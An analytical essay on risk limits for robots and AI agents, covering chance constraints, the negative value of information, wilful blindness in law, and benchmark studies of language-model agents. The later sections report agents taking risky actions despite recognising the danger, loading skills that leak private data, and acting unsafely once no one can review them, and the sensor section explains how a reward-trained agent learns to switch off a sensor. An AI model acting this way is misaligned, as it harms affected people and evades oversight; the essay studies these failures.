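Somebody must also write the benefit function, which is at least as hard as writing the cost function. People broadly agree that a broken leg is bad, but they agree much less about the value of a faster delivery, a new building or an evening's entertainment. Any gap in the function can make an unjustified risk score as justified.

### Combining the two tests

A designer might hope to gain the advantages of both a limit and a justification test by using them together. The surgeon breaks the limit for good reasons, while the user of the roulette machine stays within it but has bad reasons. As the table shows, whether each is allowed therefore depends on the rule, assuming the benefit function is right.

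| Rule | Surgeon | Roulette machine |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid acts that break the limit | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Forbid acts that aren't justified | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Forbid acts that fail both tests | Permitted | Permitted |
| Forbid acts that fail either test | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A rule that forbids an act only if it fails both tests is closest to the words "substantial and unjustifiable", if "substantial" means a fixed threshold. This rule solves the surgeon's problem and still permits Alexander's machine. Some people will think this is right for criminal law, because people shouldn't be prosecuted for every tiny risk they take. It is harder to defend as a rule for designing machines, because designers can stop a robot from frightening people without punishing anyone.

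The rule also weakens the limit, because an agent can exceed it whenever its estimate of the benefit is high enough. If the benefit function overvalues something, no level of danger forces the agent to stop. Forbidding acts that fail either test keeps the limit, but denies the surgeon's patient the best chance of survival.

Regulators sometimes use two thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those figures, regulators can ask about reasons, for instance whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a common test in safety regulation. A designer could set two thresholds for a robot, and reasons would then matter over a wide range of risks, though the surgeon would still be far above the upper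 threshold. Alexander's machine would escape that scrutiny only if its risk, over all its victims, stayed below the lower threshold.

### Why a fixed limit may still be better

The best argument for a fixed limit is that it doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of what its goals are worth. People who want to do something dangerous tend to find good reasons for it. Koessler and colleagues list preventing motivated reasoning about acceptable risk as one advantage of setting thresholds in advance. They also quote a justification test applied by the company that wants to proceed. In 2018, Google promised to proceed with AI applications that carried a material risk of harm only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

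A learning agent has a similar problem even without any self-interest. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 dangerous acts that have no benefit, and an act needs a benefit of 10 to be justified. If the agent's estimates of benefit have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4, about six of these acts will look justified. An agent that searches widely for reward is likely to find them. A fixed limit on risk would stop any of the six that exceeded it.

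The law doesn't rely on the actor's valuation either. As Simons reads the Code's commentary, a defendant needn't be aware that the risk is unjustifiable, so believing that the thrill was worth it is no defence. Joshua Dressler, another criminal law scholar, would instead require proof that the defendant realised the risk was very likely to be unjustifiable. Under New Jersey's instruction, the jury decides whether the defendant's purpose was good enough. The jury decides only after the event, so when a robot on the pavement has to act, a fixed limit is a crude substitute for the jury's judgment.

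The choice also depends on what the agent is for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes proxy agents, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes to risk are set or tightly constrained by developers. A fixed limit suits the tools, while a proxy without one is only as careful as its user.

Motivated reasoning can still distort the risk estimate, however. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk. A company that can't argue that its robot's errand is worth a 3% risk may report 0.9% instead. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than trusting the agent's valuation. If the robot hurts someone on 3% of its trips, the 0.9% estimate will eventually look wrong, but data from those trips can't establish whether delivering a pizza promptly is worth breaking someone's leg.

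Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds for the most advanced AI should inform decisions without determining them, mainly because the risk estimates are still unreliable. For a robot, the equivalent would be a limit that it can't exceed on its own authority but that a responsible person can lift for a particular case. The patient and the hospital could approve the dangerous operation, which would also supply the consent that the robot's reward leaves out. This works only when there is time to ask. When there isn't, the robot has to keep to its limit, which might mean late pizzas if it makes deliveries, but if it performs surgery, some patients will die whom it could have saved.

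## When learning about a risk makes the agent worse off

Under a conditional limit, a robot can lose reward by learning something, for example when its camera shows that the school crossing is full of children. This is odd because in ordinary decision theory, a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off.

### Why free information normally helps

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it chooses. Formal work on it goes back at least to Blackwell's comparison of experiments, according to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026). Perfect information tells the agent which state the world is in. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* explains that the expected value of perfect information is the most a planner should pay for any survey of the uncertain facts.

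Suppose action $a$ has utility $u(a)$, which depends on something unknown, and the agent sees a signal $y$ before acting. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid y]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action after each signal, while on the right it picks one action without seeing any signal. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that sees the signal can still take that same action every time.

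Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, make the same argument by counting plans. With two actions and two possible signals, an agent that sees the signal has four plans, such as "act unless there is a warning". An agent that never sees it has only the two plans that ignore it. Seeing the signal therefore adds two plans, which can't make the best available plan worse. Pozzi, Malings and Minca also prove that a signal that hardly changes the agent's beliefs has almost no value.

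This result concerns what the agent expects before the test, so a good test can still mislead it in a particular case. It also assumes that the agent knows how reliable the test is and that nobody else reacts to the outcome. A market survey, even a free one, may leave a business owner worse off if a competitor reads it too. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) studies situations like this, where information can have negative value.

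### A sensor that lowers the robot's reward

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a dark alley, for a reward of 10, or cancel the delivery, for 0. On 4% of trips someone is in the alley, and the robot will injure them if it goes through. The constraint allows at most a 5% risk of injury. A robot that can't see into the alley faces a 4% risk, so it always goes through and earns 10.

Suppose the robot now has a free motion sensor. The sensor never misses a person, but cats also set it off, so it gives a warning on 20% of trips. After a warning, the chance that someone is there is 4%/20% = 20%. A conditional limit then makes the robot cancel, and its average reward falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8. With a camera that always shows whether someone is there, the robot cancels on only 4% of trips and its average reward is 9.6. The sensor therefore lowers the robot's average reward by 2, and the camera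 lowers it by 0.4.

| What the robot can use | Conditional limit | Ex ante limit | No limit, each injury priced at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Motion sensor | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Camera | 9.6 | 10 | 9.6 |

The first two columns of figures show reward alone, and the last subtracts the price of injuries.

The proof fails under the conditional limit because the robot can no longer ignore the signal. Once the sensor has raised the probability to 20%, the limit forbids the robot from going through, so the robot's knowledge changes what it can do. Pozzi and colleagues compare a rule of this kind to a team of police officers who block the way whenever the agent's estimate of the risk gets too high.

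An ex ante limit removes the loss, because the robot is still allowed to ignore the sensor. Going through on every trip has an overall risk of 4%, whatever the robot learns on the way. But, as at the school crossing, the limit also allows the robot to go through after a warning, and even when its camera shows someone standing there. A person who went through after seeing someone on the camera would be acting knowingly, not just recklessly.

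If each injury subtracts 100 and there is no limit on risk, the blind robot averages 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 6. After a warning, going through would average 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot cancels. The sensor raises its average by 2, and the camera raises it by 3.6.

The robot with a penalty on risk makes the same choices as the robot under a conditional limit. Both go through when they know nothing, and both cancel after a warning. They differ only in how the designer scores the blind trips. A 4% risk doesn't lower the score under the conditional limit, but the penalty lowers it by 4. The sensor prevents 40 injuries per thousand trips in either case, but only the score with the penalty reflects that benefit.

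This matters most for an agent that controls its own sensors. If using a sensor is one of its actions, a learning algorithm that rewards only deliveries will teach it to leave the sensor off, because trips without the sensor earn more reward. This can happen without the agent having any desire to stay ignorant of the risk.

Learning about a risk can also make the agent better off. Suppose someone is in the alley on 6% of trips, and the sensor still warns on 20% of trips. Without the sensor, the robot would break the limit by delivering, so it has to cancel every delivery. The sensor therefore raises its reward from 0 to 8. With a penalty of 100 instead of a limit, the sensor would add only 4. A limit that binds on a pessimistic estimate, at a high confidence level, gives the agent a similar reason to collect general data, because more data usually narrows the margin for error. The incentive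 to avoid information arises when the agent is already within the limit.

### Blau's dilemma

Fifteen years after Charnes and Cooper introduced chance constraints, *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave an example in which both perfect information and a test result had negative expected value, and perfect information was the worse of the two.

In the alley the order is reversed, and the sensor reduces the robot's average earnings more than the camera does. Blau's order appears with a different sensor, one that detects only a quarter of the people and never gives a false alarm. It warns on 1% of trips. On the others, the risk is about 3%, so the robot goes through and earns 9.9 on average. This sensor is worth −0.1, compared with −0.4 for the camera. A test reduces earnings more when it gives false alarms and less when it misses people, because a missed detection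 leaves the robot free to go through.

Charnes and Cooper (1975) replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They wrote that Blau "believes" the result leads to a dilemma, and complained that he raised broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics but only hinted at how these related to chance constraints.

The dispute became part of a larger one about whether chance constraints are a sensible way to model decisions. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared them with recourse models, in which a planner can correct a decision later at a cost. They concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* replied that their simple example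 contained an error.

Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, tried to find a sensible way to value information. The planner doesn't know a parameter of the probability distribution but can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan used Bayesian methods to calculate the sample's value, first for recourse models and then for chance-constrained ones.

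LaValle's *Response* (1987) objected that Jagannathan had introduced a utility function, and that maximising it was a different problem from the chance-constrained one. In the utility problem, the expected value of information is never negative, but that doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

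LaValle's objection looks right in the case of the alley. A penalty of 100 leads to the same choices as the conditional limit, but it changes the value of the sensor from −2 to +2. A designer who replaces the limit with the penalty is therefore solving a different problem. That may well be the right thing to do, but the designer is then conceding that the original objective left something out.

### Owners who would rather not inspect

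Building regulations can have the same effect on people. Pozzi and colleagues consider an owner who must repair a structure if its probability of failure is above 10%. A repair costs the owner a third as much as a failure, so the owner would rather wait until the probability reached 33%. If the probability is just under 10%, an inspection might push it over the threshold, and the owner would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid a free inspection. If it is just above 10%, the owner would pay up to 56% of the repair cost for an inspection that might lift the requirement to repair.

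Perfect information never hurts this owner, but it can hurt the robot in the alley. An owner who knows that the structure will fail wants to repair it anyway, so the rule makes no difference. The robot's reward doesn't count injuries, so stopping gains it nothing even when harm is certain. With a penalty of 20 per injury, the robot would behave more like the owner. The camera would then raise its average reward from 9.2 to 9.6, but the motion sensor combined with the conditional limit would still lower it to 8.

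*Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends this to decisions that repeat over time. In its example, an intact component has a 4% chance of becoming damaged at each step, and a damaged one has a 12% chance of failing. The owner notices a failure immediately but can't see damage. A failure costs 1. A repair costs the owner 0.5, but society values that cost at only 0.25, so the regulator requires a repair once the probability of damage exceeds 35%. Without that rule, the owner would wait until the probability reached about 60%.

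Without a sensor, the rule never forces a repair before a failure. The component's continued operation is some evidence that it is intact, and the estimated probability of damage levels off at one third. A noisy sensor can change that. When the probability of damage is just under 35%, one free reading makes the owner worse off by about 0.08, or 8% of the cost of a failure. Having the sensor permanently makes the owner worse off by 0.16 on average.

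Li and Pozzi prove that a reading never has negative value for an owner who can follow their own best policy. The regulator can also give owners less reason to avoid readings by setting a different threshold for those with sensors. In the example, the best threshold for society rises to 44% with the noisy sensor and to 52% with a more precise one.

Pozzi and colleagues prefer to change the owner's costs. In their 10% example, a fine of about four times the repair cost for each failure and a 30% subsidy for repairs would lead the owner to choose the regulator's threshold voluntarily. The fines would cover the subsidies, and the owner would no longer have a reason to refuse an inspection. The equivalent for a learning agent is to include a penalty for harm in its objective, with the difficulties that such a penalty brings.

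Both papers assume that the regulator learns whatever the owner learns. An owner who could inspect in secret would have no reason to avoid the information, and might hide a bad result.

### Ignorance and the law

Criminal law creates a similar temptation, because negligence usually carries a lighter penalty than recklessness. Pozzi and colleagues point out that people may therefore avoid information so that they count as negligent rather than reckless. They cite an environmental clean-up project that took few soil or other field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

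The law addresses this problem through the idea of wilful blindness. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that people who avoid the facts because they suspect that full knowledge would get them into more trouble face heavier penalties than people who are innocently ignorant. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* applies the idea to companies and treats it as deliberately avoiding a reliable procedure that would have revealed the truth. It contrasts this with a negligent company that trains a medical diagnosis system mostly on one demographic group and never builds the means to discover the flaw.

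A conditional limit has no such exception. The blind robot complies whether its designer couldn't afford a sensor or removed one after noticing that it lowered reward. A designer can close this gap by making the sensor compulsory, or by applying the limit to what the agent could reasonably have found out. The second option is closer to the law, but somebody has to decide what is reasonable, which is much the same judgement courts make about negligence.

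The two standards also differ because a formal limit applies to an estimated probability, while recklessness requires awareness of a risk. If the software calculates a 20% risk, the limit applies even if the calculation is wrong and nobody reads it. Awareness doesn't require a number. A courier who hears voices in the alley and cycles through at full speed may be reckless without having estimated a probability. A courier whose device has calculated a 20% risk, but who never looks at the figure, is not consciously disregarding it.

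An estimate can still be useful evidence about the people responsible. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses that the Hand formula for negligence requires, which are usually speculative. This would help courts, but it would also give companies another reason not to calculate the risk.

It is much harder to say whether the system itself is aware of anything. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* asks how anyone could define a model's mental state, and whether a court should look at the model or at the human who handed the decision over to it. Language models make the question more pressing because they can describe a danger fluently when asked.

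### Agents that know the risk when asked

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared language models' statements about risky actions with their behaviour as agents. The agents could use tools such as email or a command line, which another language model simulated. The researchers ran several agents on 144 tasks and collected 934 records of their behaviour. They kept the records in which an agent had done something risky, then removed near-duplicates and unsuitable cases, leaving 328.

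Each case became three tests:

1. In the knowledge test, the model read a short summary, such as an agent deleting files to free up space without checking whether they mattered, and had to say whether this was risky.
2. In the identification test, it read the full record of the agent's actions and answered the same question.
3. In the execution test, it received the record up to the point just before the risky action and had to continue the task itself. It passed only if a language model acting as judge gave its next actions the top safety score.

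All nine models passed the knowledge test in more than 98% of cases. They averaged 78.2% on identification and 13.3% on execution. The table shows five of the models and adds two versions of the execution test. In one, the instructions included safety guidelines. In the other, a second copy of the model checked each proposed action, using an abstract summary of the situation, and could send it back for revision.

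| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety guidelines | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

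The gap between identification and execution was no smaller in more capable models, at least among these, which date from 2023 to early 2025.

Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100% on the first two tests. Because the researchers also chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, an execution score of 13.3% doesn't mean that agents behave dangerously 87% of the time in ordinary use.

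The results also don't show conscious disregard, which requires awareness of the risk at the moment of acting. A driver who knows that running a red light is dangerous, but runs one without seeing it, hasn't consciously disregarded that danger. The models improved greatly when given a few safety guidelines, which suggests that they often failed to apply their knowledge. That looks more like inattention, but this is only an analogy, since nobody knows whether a model's failure resembles a person's.

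Two newer studies look at what agents report about a risk during the task. For *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), Liu, Hui and colleagues collected 263 risky "skills" from public marketplaces. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular job, and these hid dangers such as leaking private data. They tested 15 combinations of models and agent software in a sealed environment. Depending on the combination, agents took the unsafe action without giving any warning in about 13% to 49% of runs, and took it despite reporting the risk in about 2% to 8%.

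Agents therefore gave a warning in 7% to 30% of unsafe runs. This may overstate the share that resembles conscious disregard, because it includes runs in which the agent warned the user only after the damage was done. It may also understate that share, because an agent that noticed the danger and kept quiet would count as unaware.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models write out their reasoning before acting in 1,249 situations, and judged the reasoning and the action separately. Models that recognised a risk generally acted more safely, and unsafe actions most often followed reasoning that never mentioned the danger. But when the small model Llama 3.1 8B spelled out the harm that could follow, about half of its actions were unsafe.

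Small changes in the situation also affected whether models acted safely. In one case, models that had withheld customers' personal data sent it to an outsider once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. Of the 86 cases in which a model had first acted safely, 45 became unsafe when nobody could review the action.

Shang and colleagues define awareness as what appears in an agent's written reasoning, and their human judges agreed less about awareness than about whether an action was safe. Written reasoning may also omit what actually produced the action. It is better evidence about the operator, who becomes aware of the risk by reading that the agent foresaw an injury and went ahead. If the operator then leaves the agent running unchanged, a court can apply the ordinary test of recklessness to the operator without deciding what the model knew.
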